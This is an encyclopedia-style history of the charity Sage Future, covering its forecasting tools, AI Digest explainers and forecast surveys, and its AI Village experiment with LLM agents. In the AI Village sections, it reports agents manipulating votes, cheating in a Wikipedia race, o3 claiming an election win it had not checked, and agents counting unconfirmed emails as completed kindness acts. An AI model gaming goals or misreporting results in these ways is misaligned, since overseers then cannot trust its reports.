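# Sage (Sage Future): founding, mission and history

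## What Sage is and how it was founded in 2022

Sage, in full Sage Future Inc, is a small American charity that makes free software and public demonstrations to help people think about the future, especially that of artificial intelligence. It is unrelated to the academic publisher, the accounting-software company or Sage Bionetworks. Charity Navigator's *Sage Future Inc* lists it at an address in Dover, Delaware, as a 501(c)(3) organisation, so it is tax-exempt and US donors can deduct their gifts. AI Digest, Sage's website of interactive explainers about AI, gives its mission as "to build tools to make sense of the future". Sage also has Fatebook, a tool for recording and scoring one's own predictions, and Quantified Intuitions, a set of games for forecasting training. Its main project now is the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents (models that take actions on a computer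 over many steps) share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, counted 27 agents there, running for eight hours a day.

Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in 2022 to supply researchers with forecasts, but they gave that up as its main work within months.

### Forecasts, calibration and questions that resolve

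A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number, such as a 70% chance that a certain bill becomes law this year, where most people would write "likely". If one reader takes "plausible" to mean a 10% chance and another takes it to mean more than 50%, they can agree that an event is plausible without noticing that they disagree about its probability.

Forecasters who state their predictions as numbers can also keep score. They are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes at least dozens of forecasts. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says "30%" every morning has excellent calibration but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Forecasters therefore often use the Brier score, which rewards both calibration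 and informative forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 95% forecast scores 0.0025 or about 0.90.

The average of several people's forecasts tends to beat the average individual forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, start from this standard definition of the "wisdom of crowds". Suppose one forecaster says 60%, another says 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain is the same size if the event doesn't happen. The best forecaster may still do better than the crowd, which is a reason to look for people with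 strong records.

All of this depends on a resolvable question, meaning one worded so that everyone will later agree on the answer. "Will governments take the risks of AI seriously?" is not resolvable. "Will a US federal law requiring a licence to train large AI models be in force on 31 December 2030?" comes much closer, once the question-writer has defined "large". But the second question is narrower, so a researcher interested in the first may learn little from a good forecast on the second. Sage's first plan failed largely because of this trade-off.

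### Why there was money for forecasting

The demand came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of its decisions rest on guesses about the distant or unusual future, and it has never had enough researchers to investigate them all. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, a report on an earlier experiment, illustrates the hope that forecasters might extend the work of scarce researchers. The experimenters treated their result as a tentative "existence proof" and still wanted more rigorous evidence and a better ratio of benefit to cost.

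Funders were willing to fund forecasting projects. Asya Bergal of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within the movement, reported a $200,000 grant in February 2022 that paid three people for four months to build Manifold Markets, a site where users bet play money on questions they write themselves. Open Philanthropy, a much larger US grant-maker, has also funded the forecasting site Metaculus. Its grants include $5.5 million to develop the platform, a further $3 million for 2023 and $2.75 million for 2024. Sage's funding was small compared with these grants.

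Sage's founders Lifland and Yagudin belonged to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. Around the start of 2022, they and a colleague won a second consecutive season on a forecasting platform for US policy questions. According to that colleague, their relative Brier score, which measures accuracy relative to competitors, was about twice as good as the next team's, and the three held the top three all-time places among 1,035 contenders.

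### The first plan

Lifland began working full-time on Sage as its director in mid-January 2022. The organisation officially came into existence in April. Ho was the founding engineer, and Yagudin advised part-time.

Sage planned to build a pilot version of a forecasting platform and to pay a team of forecasters to answer questions that mattered to high-impact research. Payment was sensible to test because people on public forecasting sites answer whatever they enjoy answering, so a question that would help one researcher with one decision may get no answers.

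The money came from the Future Fund, the grant-making arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had opened in late February 2022. In its first public update, that June, it said its main objective for the year was "bold and decisive tests of new funding models", chiefly an open call for applications and a regranting programme, in which people outside the fund recommended grants. An aggregator of public grants lists Sage's award as $700,000. Sage's accounts are consistent with that figure but don't prove it. Its income for 2022 was about $721,600, calculated from data on Siviq, a site that republishes the yearly tax returns of US charities. Sage records income when the cash arrives, so a $700,000 grant paid in full that year would account for all but about $22,000 of it.

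The platform got as far as a beta version, which its developers thought was decent and planned to open-source. The forecasting pilot went badly, and Sage gave two reasons.

One difficulty was writing questions that could be resolved. Sage wanted to forecast the cruxes of AI governance, the points a disagreement depends on, so that settling them would change what somebody does. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether governments should license AI developers, and the real issue between them is whether companies would obey the spirit of such a rule. No official statistic will measure that. A question-writer can substitute something countable, such as the number of fines in the first two years, but a low number could mean either obedience or weak enforcement, so neither researcher would have to change their mind.

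The other was time, since talented forecasters had little to spare, even for pay. Yagudin, one of the best, was only part-time at Sage. Sage kept building Samotsvety's capacity and occasionally took forecasting jobs that looked important enough. When Lifland spoke to Gooen in *Eli Lifland on navigating the AI alignment landscape*, Samotsvety had about 15 forecasters and was still considering how to produce forecasts for clients.

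### Lifland's doubts and the change of course

In an outline, *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, Lifland argued that crowd forecasts do good mainly by improving important decisions. For that to happen, he wrote, decision-makers must be willing to use forecasts, and the forecasts must be accurate and well reasoned enough for them to trust. The questions must also have answers that would affect their decisions, such as how Open Philanthropy should divide its grants within global health, or whether AI researchers should prepare for a fast or a slow "takeoff" (the rise of AI to far beyond human ability). In *elifland's shortform*, he named three bottlenecks, which were creating important questions, getting forecasters to spend time on them, and getting forecasters to collaborate. Sage had run into the first two almost immediately.

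By mid-2022 Lifland had come to think that AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was extremely important, and that crowd forecasting was not a promising way to work on it. He later wrote that he was also having a hard time personally. In July he left his full-time role and became a part-time adviser.

Lifland still had doubts in 2024. Writing again as elifland in a discussion of forecasting grants, he agreed with a view he had heard from others, that effective altruists greatly overrate forecasting as a cause to fund and everyone else greatly underrates it. Part of his argument was more fundamental than the reasons Sage gave for the failed pilot. Strong generalist forecasters have proved themselves mostly on short-term questions, often about geopolitics, but nobody would ask them for the best move in a chess game, which takes expertise in chess. Lifland found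 it very unclear which of these long-term AI forecasting resembles more. If it is closer to chess, a paid team of generalists was unsuited to Sage's purpose, even with well-worded questions and forecasters who had plenty of time.

He still thought somebody should try again to write questions on which AI-safety researchers truly disagree, though he called it "kind of wild" that there had been so little success. As an example, he cited two prominent researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who tried to find a bet that captured their dispute about takeoff speeds but found only a loosely related one. Sage's inexperience as a young organisation therefore doesn't fully explain its difficulty with questions.

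In the same discussion, Ozzie Gooen, who also works on forecasting, was more hopeful. He said that Metaculus, Manifold and Samotsvety had been valuable for effective altruists' decisions. Lifland replied that he would love this to be true and was open to a compelling analysis. He also described himself as more pessimistic about forecasting than most people at Sage and Samotsvety. Sage continued to work on forecasting after he stepped back.

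Sage dropped the idea of answering other people's questions for them. Ho and a few helpers turned instead to small apps that train people to make their own estimates, which became Quantified Intuitions. This avoided both of the pilot's problems. Training questions are easy to resolve because the question-writer can already know the answer, and users supply their own time. Ho wrote most of the software within a few months, then moved to an advisory role in October 2022 to work at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. That left Sage with some products, a good deal of money and no founder working there full-time.

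### Binksmith's arrival

Adam Binksmith, who appears in older sources as Adam Binks, filled the gap. He had been a doctoral student in human-computer interaction at the University of St Andrews and had worked at Clearer Thinking, which makes online tools for better reasoning. His doctoral research, on mapping tools for forecasting and thinking, was close to what Sage had just started to build. He did a work trial at Sage in November 2022, continued part-time over the winter and joined full-time in February 2023, leaving his doctorate unfinished. He now directs Sage.

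Binksmith has been Sage's public face ever since, but he did not found it. AI Digest's hiring page, *Member of Technical Staff*, lists him as director and Lifland, Ho and Yagudin as "Founding Advisors". *Eli Lifland*, a short biography on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, describes Lifland as a cofounder of Sage. *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, bills Binksmith as "founder of AI Digest", which is fair because he started AI Digest within Sage in 2023, though Yagudin had developed the initial concept.

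On the same hiring page, AI Digest misleadingly dates Sage's founding to "late 2022", although Lifland had been at work since January and the organisation had officially existed since April. Sage's tax returns for 2023 and 2024, both on Siviq, give 2022 as the year of formation but no month. The accounts show that Sage spent about $228,000 in 2022, nearly as much as in the whole of 2023, and an organisation that began in the last weeks of the year could hardly have spent that much. "Late 2022" fits the training apps and Binksmith's trial much better, and may be a loose way of dating the start of Sage in its present form. The "Established 2024" on GoFundMe's *Sage Future, Inc* page is wrong as a founding date.

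### The collapse of FTX

Binksmith's trial took place in the same month that Sage's funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (Cameron, 2025, *Under The Radar*), so Sage could expect no second grant from the fund. Sage seems to have already received the first grant. It ended 2022 with $493,694 in cash, according to figures on Siviq, and that money covered its spending of about $230,000 in 2023, when it received no donations.

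FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was collecting assets to repay customers and other creditors, could sue grantees to recover grants they had already received. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives November 2024 as the deadline for such claims and notes that the estate appeared not to have sought an extension. After that date, a grantee was probably safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against it and it had not agreed to pause the time limit.

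Sage appears to have published nothing about whether the estate ever approached it or whether it paid anything back. Its legal fees rose from $15,288 in 2023 to $215,866 in 2024, the year of the deadline. The 2024 return on Siviq lists no purpose for the fees, and a charity can have a large legal bill for many reasons, so it is unclear whether the increase was related to the estate.

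## From forecasting tools to explaining AI

After the failed forecasting pilot, Sage made tools for people who wanted to become better forecasters themselves. A year later it also began showing people what AI can already do, and this gradually became its main work.

### Quantified Intuitions

Quantified Intuitions opened in 2022 with two games. In the calibration game, the player answers each trivia question with a range, such as an 80% confidence interval, which the player is 80% sure contains the answer. It takes many questions to show whether a player's ranges are too narrow. Out of fifty 80% intervals, about forty should contain the answer, and a player who manages only twenty-five is badly overconfident. Many of the first questions came from a set of flashcards on key numbers for effective altruists, according to *Quantified Intuitions*, the post that announced the site. Sage later added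 a deck on how the world has changed over 200 years.

*Introducing Pastcasting* points out that calibration training doesn't teach anyone to find a base rate (how often similar things have happened), extrapolate a trend or judge a news source. People can practice those skills on public forecasting sites, but they may wait months or years to learn whether they were right. The second game, Pastcasting, removes the wait by reusing old questions from two such sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open.

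The player forecasts from a "vantage" date in the past, when the question was still open, and can use a search engine that returns only pages from before that date. Because websites edit their old pages, the search engine also fetches archived copies, though this is slower. The player then enters a probability and immediately learns the answer.

Pastcasting scores players against the crowd that originally forecast the question, using a relative log score. In its usual form, this is the logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the crowd's probability. A player who says 80% when the crowd said 60% gains about 0.29 if the event happens and loses about 0.69 if it doesn't. Anyone who copies the crowd scores zero. The rule is "strictly proper", which means players do best on average by stating what they believe. A player who believes 80% can expect to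 gain about 0.09 by saying so, but to lose about 0.05 by exaggerating to 95%.

The game's weak point is that players may already know how a question turned out. They can skip it if they do, but Sage relies on their honesty. One player found that the descriptions of 2 of 30 questions gave away the result. Another remembered that certain events had happened but not that they had happened after the deadline, and wasn't sure the game helped more than ordinary forecasting did.

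Sage added the Estimation Game in February 2023. Each month, Sage set ten "Fermi" questions, in which players estimate a quantity by combining easier guesses. To estimate how many piano tuners work in New York, a player might guess the number of pianos, how often each needs tuning and how many a tuner can do in a year. People played alone or in teams, with a global leaderboard, and a round took 10 to 40 minutes. *Announcing the first monthly Estimation Game* explains that people had often told Sage they wanted this sort of practice but never got around to it, so Sage gave them a monthly occasion. Sage also supplied materials for local groups to run the game as an event.

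### Fatebook

Fatebook is for predictions people make in their own lives and work. Sage first built it for Slack, a workplace chat program, and opened the website in July 2023. It is free and open source, and predictions stay private unless the user shares them.

*Fatebook for Chrome*, which introduced a browser extension, describes an example of making and scoring a prediction. Someone writing a report on AI in Google Docs wants to record an 80% chance that OpenAI will make the most capable language model of 2026. The writer presses Ctrl-Shift-F, types the prediction, hits enter and embeds it in the report, where colleagues can add their own probabilities. In 2026 Fatebook sends a reminder, and the writer marks the prediction YES, NO or AMBIGUOUS. The result counts towards the writer's track record, which includes a calibration chart and a Brier score.

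This question would have been a poor one for Sage's pilot, because "most capable" could mean many things. The ambiguity matters less on Fatebook, where the writer decides how the question came out and no stranger has to agree. The drawback is that the track record's reliability depends on the writer's honesty.

In Slack, a user types "/forecast" and a question, and anyone in the channel can answer. *Fatebook for Slack* lists the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Samotsvety among the early testers. Daniel Reeves, cofounder of the goal-tracking company Beeminder, gives an example on the *Fatebook for Slack* product page. Reeves's team asked whether, if they released a feature as a trial, they would later release it to everyone. A low probability would have been a reason not to build it. The team was forecasting its own decision, a question an outside forecaster would have little reason to answer.

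Under the standard Brier score, an 80% forecast gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Fatebook apparently doubles these figures to 0.08 and 1.28, according to *What is a good Brier score?*, a blog post by one outsider. Sage's own descriptions of Fatebook don't give the formula. The doubled version is the original form of the score, which adds the error on "yes" to the error on "no". Doubling doesn't change anyone's rank, but it matters when comparing scores across sites. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the standard scale and 0.5 on the doubled one.

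A more serious problem is that the average score depends on which questions people choose. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on coin flips, but only 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. *A complaint about using average Brier scores*, written by a user who had just added Fatebook to a team's Slack, describes a new reluctance to forecast very uncertain events, where forecasts are often most useful. Fatebook also shows a relative Brier score, which compares people on the same questions, but this can't help with a prediction that nobody else has made. Some users didn't want a team leaderboard because they feared people would chase the score, and Sage gave the idea low priority.

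### AI Digest

Sage's forecasting tools were for people who already wanted to forecast. In October 2023, it started AI Digest to reach policymakers and the public. AI Digest says its staff choose topics by forecasting which AI capabilities will matter most over the coming months and years. They then study those capabilities with outside researchers and through their own experiments, and build interactive explainers and demonstrations from what they find.

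AI Digest's June 2025 fundraising page, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, describes the staff's approach. They want readers to interact with real output from AI models and learn things that help them predict AI more accurately. They prefer to cover capabilities that could change how AI affects the world, such as deception and speeding up AI research, and they try to keep each piece short.

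AI Digest had published ten explainers and demos by then. The most popular was "How fast is AI improving?", from 2023, which reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. None of AI Digest's later articles did well there. By 2025 the explainer needed an overhaul, and the staff wanted a design that would stay current as models improved. Another explainer covered a paper in which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rated them by how long the tasks they could complete would take a skilled person. AI Digest also published a timeline of AI forecasts and advertised it on Reddit with a video scrolling down the page. Binksmith gave interviews about a demo on elections to *WIRED* and *The Deep View*, but neither ran an article.

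### The survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, people were arguing about whether AI progress was about to stall. AI Digest invited its readers to give numerical forecasts in a survey that combined Sage's work on forecasting with its work on explaining AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the questions under a small contract, recorded in Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions*.

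The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 forecasters. They predicted what AI's scores on five benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI would be at the end of 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) noted in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score already beat the median forecast that earlier respondents had made for the end of 2025.

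The research group Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
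| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

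The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and much too low on Cybench. Epoch AI read their reasons and found that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. The survey also gave them a starting point that was too low, because its makers didn't know that US government testers had already measured 45% on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when it believed the outcome was 66.3%, but the corrected figure shows that the forecast was less accurate than it had thought.

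Public concern rose far less than forecast, but Epoch AI was most struck by revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The forecast was too low partly because its starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, the tripling some forecasters expected would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

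OpenAI's danger ratings had looked easy to resolve because the company published them itself. But in April 2025 it replaced its rating system and stopped rating persuasion. A month later, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark two of the four questions as ambiguous, one on persuasion and one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the final results, only the persuasion question went unresolved. The weapons question resolved as "yes", which the median forecaster had given a 30% chance. Lifland made the judgement calls that were still needed and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard, as he explained in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

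AI Digest had found most of the forecasters through its newsletter and its X account, so they were not a representative sample of experts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The AI Futures Project said the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that such machines are on track for 2030. But forecasters who expected them later were about as accurate, so the survey gives little reason to prefer the earlier date.

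The first survey also faced the trade-off that caused Sage's pilot to fail. Questions about benchmark scores are easy to resolve, but, as Epoch AI pointed out, doing well on RE-Bench's tidy tasks doesn't show that AI can automate real research. The forecasters did worse on the questions closest to AI's effects on the world. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the gain people get from using AI. The full results won't be available until the year ends.

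### How Sage changed its stated mission

Sage used to describe its purpose as "helping impactful communities figure out what's true", the wording on its LessWrong forum profile, Sage Future. In its tax return for 2023, republished by Siviq, Sage added that it focused on helping people forecast and reduce the risk of catastrophes, "particularly global existential risks from emerging technologies and future pandemics". Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Sage now says only that it builds tools to make sense of the future.

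Siviq also has a line about fostering "probabilistic thinking" and improving forecasting accuracy. It appears above the return and matches neither of the mission statements Sage gave there. Siviq may have written this summary itself, so it's weak evidence that Sage ever described itself that way.

The current wording omits the "impactful communities", which seems to have meant effective altruists and others whose decisions Sage thought especially important. It also omits catastrophes, pandemics and forecasting. Sage added "tools" and a very broad subject, the future, but oddly not AI, the subject of most of its recent work.

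### How explaining AI is supposed to help

Sage gave a much more specific account of its aims when it sought money for AI Digest in 2025. It hoped to help the educated public who follow AI, and policy professionals, including people at think tanks, understand AI better, so that their opinions and advocacy would influence governments, above all the US government. It also expected some policymakers to come across good explainers themselves. Sage wanted to reach people who work at or around AI companies too, since they might change how those companies behave. It was more hopeful about governments than about companies, though not confident.

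Sage chose not to write mainly for policymakers, even though its ultimate goal was better decisions by governments and AI companies. Policy wasn't the team's expertise, and some advisers had said Sage would do more good by giving weight to a broader audience. It was most likely to reconsider if it hired someone with policy experience, ideally in Washington. In the longer term, Sage wanted AI Digest to be a trusted source during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI improves extremely fast.

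The UK civil service used two of Sage's products, "How fast is AI improving?" and a demo of AI agents, in training materials on frontier AI. This was Sage's best evidence of influence. Several courses on AI safety and policy also used Sage's materials. The mailing list had about 15,000 subscribers in June 2025. AI Digest's following on X had grown from about 800 to about 3,800 in two and a half months, and included a senior White House adviser on AI.

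All of this comes from Sage's own fundraising page, and most of it concerns reach. The civil service training is stronger evidence than the follower counts, because somebody in government judged the material good enough to teach from, but it doesn't show that any official made a different decision. AI Digest admitted that it couldn't easily measure its reach among policy professionals or its effects on them. It planned to collect anecdotes and weight them by importance, without worrying too much about page views. Its hypothetical example was a White House aide who changes a top official's mind by using one of its charts in a conversation. Sage would probably never hear about that, which is a fair reason to think that anecdotes undercount its influence. But it also means that Sage could be having very little effect and not find out.

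Joel Becker, who gave money to Sage in 2025, was less excited about AI Digest's explainers than about the AI Village. Becker thought the explainers were well executed, but that more people were already doing similar work.

### What became of the forecasting tools

Binksmith led both AI Digest and what Sage called its epistemics projects (tools for working out what is true) until about January 2025, when he stopped leading the epistemics projects. In June, a separate team was still exploring "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to help people reason and forecast, and was raising its own money.

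In a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Sage said it would probably let Fatebook users forecast quantities and dates as well as yes-or-no events, and improve the service for organisations. It also wanted to experiment with AI tools and look into custom software for teams such as grant-makers. Sage said the project might fail if usage did not grow, particularly among the teams it most wanted to help, or if the evidence did not support its theory of change and Sage did not switch to something better.

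Sage doesn't seem to have announced any product from the epistemics team since then, or said that the team has closed. The older tools have lasted longer. Around the start of 2025 Sage released a page where people could write down predictions for their year, and Binksmith was still helping to maintain Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions that June. According to the Chrome Web Store's *Fatebook for Chrome* page, Sage updated the extension on 27 September 2025, but it has only 280 users. Sage's donation page, *Sage Future*, still lists Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions among its projects. But MATS's *Shoshannah Tekofsky*, a profile of one of Sage's staff, describes Sage only as "the nonprofit that runs AI Digest and the AI Village".

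## The AI Village, from 2025

Sage opened the AI Village in April 2025. It had found with "How fast is AI improving?" that an explainer about AI soon goes out of date. The Village can stay more up to date because Sage replaces its models as companies release new ones.

The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves explosively in that year. In August 2024, he pitched Sage the idea of 100 agents, each with its own computer and its own goal, and an audience watching everything they did. Sage tried the idea with four agents and one shared goal, and Kokotajlo became an adviser on the project.

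In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Kokotajlo compares the Village to a row of pictures made from the same prompt by successive versions of Midjourney, an image generator. The row shows how fast the pictures improved, which is hard to tell from revenue or benchmark scores. Kokotajlo wanted the Village to make agents' progress as easy to see. Most benchmarks give an agent a well-defined task, but an agent in the Village has to work out what a vague goal requires and what it is capable of, and it can ask people for help. Kokotajlo also hoped the Village would reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, and that it would go viral often enough to teach the public what was happening in AI.

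Binksmith's reasons were closer to those behind AI Digest. In 2025, a member of the public who wanted to see an agent at work could pay $200 a month for OpenAI's Operator and come up with tasks for it, or watch the Village for free. When a reader of *Season recap of the village*, Sage's report on the first month, suggested giving the agents a text-only browser, the reply was that this would limit them and be harder for visitors to follow.

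### How an agent works

Each agent has a Linux computer, a Google account and access to the group chat. It receives screenshots and responds with simple actions, such as moving the mouse, clicking or typing.

Kozobarich describes the loop each agent follows. A session starts with a prompt that describes the agent, the Village and the available tools. The prompt also contains the current goal, recent chat messages, the agent's memory file and some of its recent computer history. The agent reasons about what to do next and takes one action. After 40 actions, it has to stop and decide what to add to its memory file. If the file has grown too long, the agent writes a shorter version. The next session's prompt includes the updated file.

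Even a small job can take several sessions. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took four sessions to send one email. It filled in the address in the first, the subject in the second and the body in the third, then pressed Send in the fourth. After each session, it left a note of what remained.

Summarising is the weak point. An agent may forget something and repeat the work, but Kozobarich thinks a false memory is harder to correct. A note such as "I verified before reporting" can survive several rounds of shortening after the doubts about it have been dropped, and other agents may then build on the mistake. The agents have tried to prevent such problems by writing handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learned, but they rarely reread them, so they learn the same lessons again. They can now search the Village's history, but that hasn't solved the problem either.

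### The first results

The first four agents were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Sage asked them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. Running for about two hours a day over 30 days, they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Computing and infrastructure cost about $3,700 a month, excluding staff time, though Sage never meant the Village to be an efficient way to raise money.

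Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the agents. It set up the fundraising page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. It also drafted a thank-you email to donors but made up the address, and a human had to explain why the email wouldn't arrive. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. All the agents spent a lot of time writing unnecessary documents and progress trackers. They didn't discover until day 35 that they each had a separate computer.

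For their second goal, the agents chose to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They couldn't secure a venue in time, so they held the event in Dolores Park, in San Francisco, and 23 people came. Larissa Schiavo, who had offered to help after seeing a tweet about the event on 17 June, ran it for them and later wrote about the experience. In an interview that summer on The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith discussed these results and worse behaviour, such as agents manipulating votes.

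The agents had some help from human visitors, who could talk to them in the group chat. Visitors gave them ideas, but also often distracted them with requests for cat videos or maths tutoring in Spanish. Someone from Lighthaven, a venue that the agents had approached for their event, commented on Kokotajlo's pitch that Lighthaven had declined largely because hosting the event there would have felt "more fake" than holding it at a mainstream venue. The commenter wanted to know whether the agents could win over strangers, since the people helping them already cared about AI safety. Binksmith mostly agreed. Sage was already experimenting with closing the chat to visitors, and later made it agent-only.

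The agents ran another fundraiser for the Village's first anniversary, this time for Doctors Without Borders. Tekofsky, who works at Sage, reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that they were far more capable than the 2025 agents but raised only $510. Tekofsky thinks the main reason is that fewer people were following along, since most donations the first time had come from the audience. Agents had also become less of a novelty. Another likely cause is that Sage no longer allowed unsolicited outreach, a rule that one of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), mentioned in a progress report, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*. The first total therefore reflects the size of the audience more than the agents' skill at raising money.

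### Growth

The Village went from running three hours a day to four on 22 October 2025, according to AI Digest's timeline, and by that December it had ten agents. In August 2026, Kozobarich counted 27 agents running eight hours a day. But Sage's hiring page lists four hours a day, and the FAQ on its AI Village blog lists 20 hours a week, which is the same if the agents work only on weekdays. Sage probably hasn't updated these pages, so eight hours is the better figure for now.

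The agents' goals have become more varied too. They have run merchandise stores, competed at chess, given each other therapy and tried to forecast AI progress. Each goal lasts one to three weeks, and every few weeks the agents choose their own. Sage's staff say they rarely intervene. They usually send a message to start each goal and one to four more during the week to steer the agents.

### Science or communications?

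Joel Becker, one of the Village's funders, thought Sage was running a promising scientific project as if it were a communications project. In comments on AI Digest's fundraising page, Becker called something like the Village "one of the most interesting science (not comms!!!) plays in AI today". AI models were close to the top score on nearly every hard technical benchmark, but the Village's agents couldn't carry out basic experiments. Becker wanted to know why, but said people couldn't yet learn much from the Village because it was unclear whether the set-up brought out the best the models could do, and the effective sample size was "tiny".

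Events from the first month illustrate Becker's point. GPT-4o kept putting itself to sleep, and Sage never worked out why. The cause may have been the model or the software Sage had built around it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a fundraising page and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to, but each had only one attempt. Adding agents helps less than one might expect because they all share a chat. If one agent reports something false and the other 26 act on it, the result is closer to a single observation than to 27 independent ones.

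The obvious remedy is to run the same goal many times, changing one thing at a time. The 2026 fundraiser didn't do this, because the models, the chat and the audience size had all changed since 2025. Repeated runs would cost more and would replace one continuous story with many near-identical ones that few people would want to watch.

Becker suspected that Sage's staff thought of the project mainly as communications, and Binksmith had said much the same in the comments on the first month's report. Binksmith saw the Village primarily as a more accessible way of presenting what AI could already do, rather than as novel research, so Sage had a single official run and didn't try to reproduce its results.

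Some people doubted that the Village was a good way to communicate about AI. A commenter with long experience of briefing policymakers told Binksmith that seemingly harmless agents wouldn't help policymakers understand the risks of AI, and that a few frightening demonstrations would work better. Binksmith answered that Sage wanted people to understand AI well enough to reach their own view, and that the Village wasn't an advocacy project. Another commenter, writing under Kokotajlo's pitch after months of watching, had concluded that the agents were so lovable that viewers ended up rooting for them and thinking AI was mostly harmless. Sage had seen some bad behaviour, including cheating in a race through Wikipedia pages, and OpenAI's o3 had claimed to have won a leadership election without checking the results. But Binksmith said Sage had reported the agents as cooperative and clumsy because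 that was how they had generally behaved.

Kokotajlo replied that if the Village made people expect slower progress, that might be correct and valuable. He was more worried that it made the models look worse than they were, because the software around them was poor, they hadn't been trained to use it and they got in each other's way. This is Becker's first objection, and it applies equally to communications. Sage wants visitors to predict AI more accurately, and they can't do that if the limits they see are those of Sage's software rather than the models.

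Another objection was that if the Village became a good, repeatable measure of what agents can do, AI companies could use it as a target and make their agents more capable sooner. Kokotajlo admitted that this was the main way the project could do harm. He pointed out that the same is true of METR's tests, and said he was taking "a leap of faith in humanity" that the benefit of a better-informed public would outweigh the help to companies. His wild guess was that AI-safety funders should spend $4 million a year on the Village. Several commenters thought this was far too much for a project that didn't work directly on making AI safe.

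Sage has since done more of what Becker wanted. By mid-2025 it had finished a trial run for researchers at Cooperative AI, in which the agents' interests partly conflicted. AI Digest's *Village blog* analyses whether agents can fool each other, how the models' personalities differ, and the errors and possible lies in what they tell people. Erik Jenner, another donor, had asked for such work because people who had followed the Village closely seemed to have learned things about the models that they hadn't written down. Sage has also mentored researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme, and advertised for staff to study how models behave.

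The Village is still not a controlled experiment. Kozobarich calls it "closer to a field site" and cites recent work on "open-world evaluations", according to which researchers need long, messy settings to find out how teams of agents will behave in real workplaces. Wiblin (2026), at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, counts the Village among the "odd experiments" that are still the best attempts to measure how much worse AI does at messy work than at tidy tests. That supports Becker's view of what the Village could be, but it also reflects how few good alternatives there are.

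### The "random acts of kindness" emails

On 22 December 2025 Binksmith gave the ten agents a holiday goal. They had five days to be kind to a variety of people, as often and as impressively as they could. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents decided to send thank-you emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), whose narrative is a Claude-written summary that may contain mistakes, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts. The agents had largely dropped the condition about appreciation, and counted an act as done once they had carefully checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the email was in the Sent folder. The summary mentions only one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

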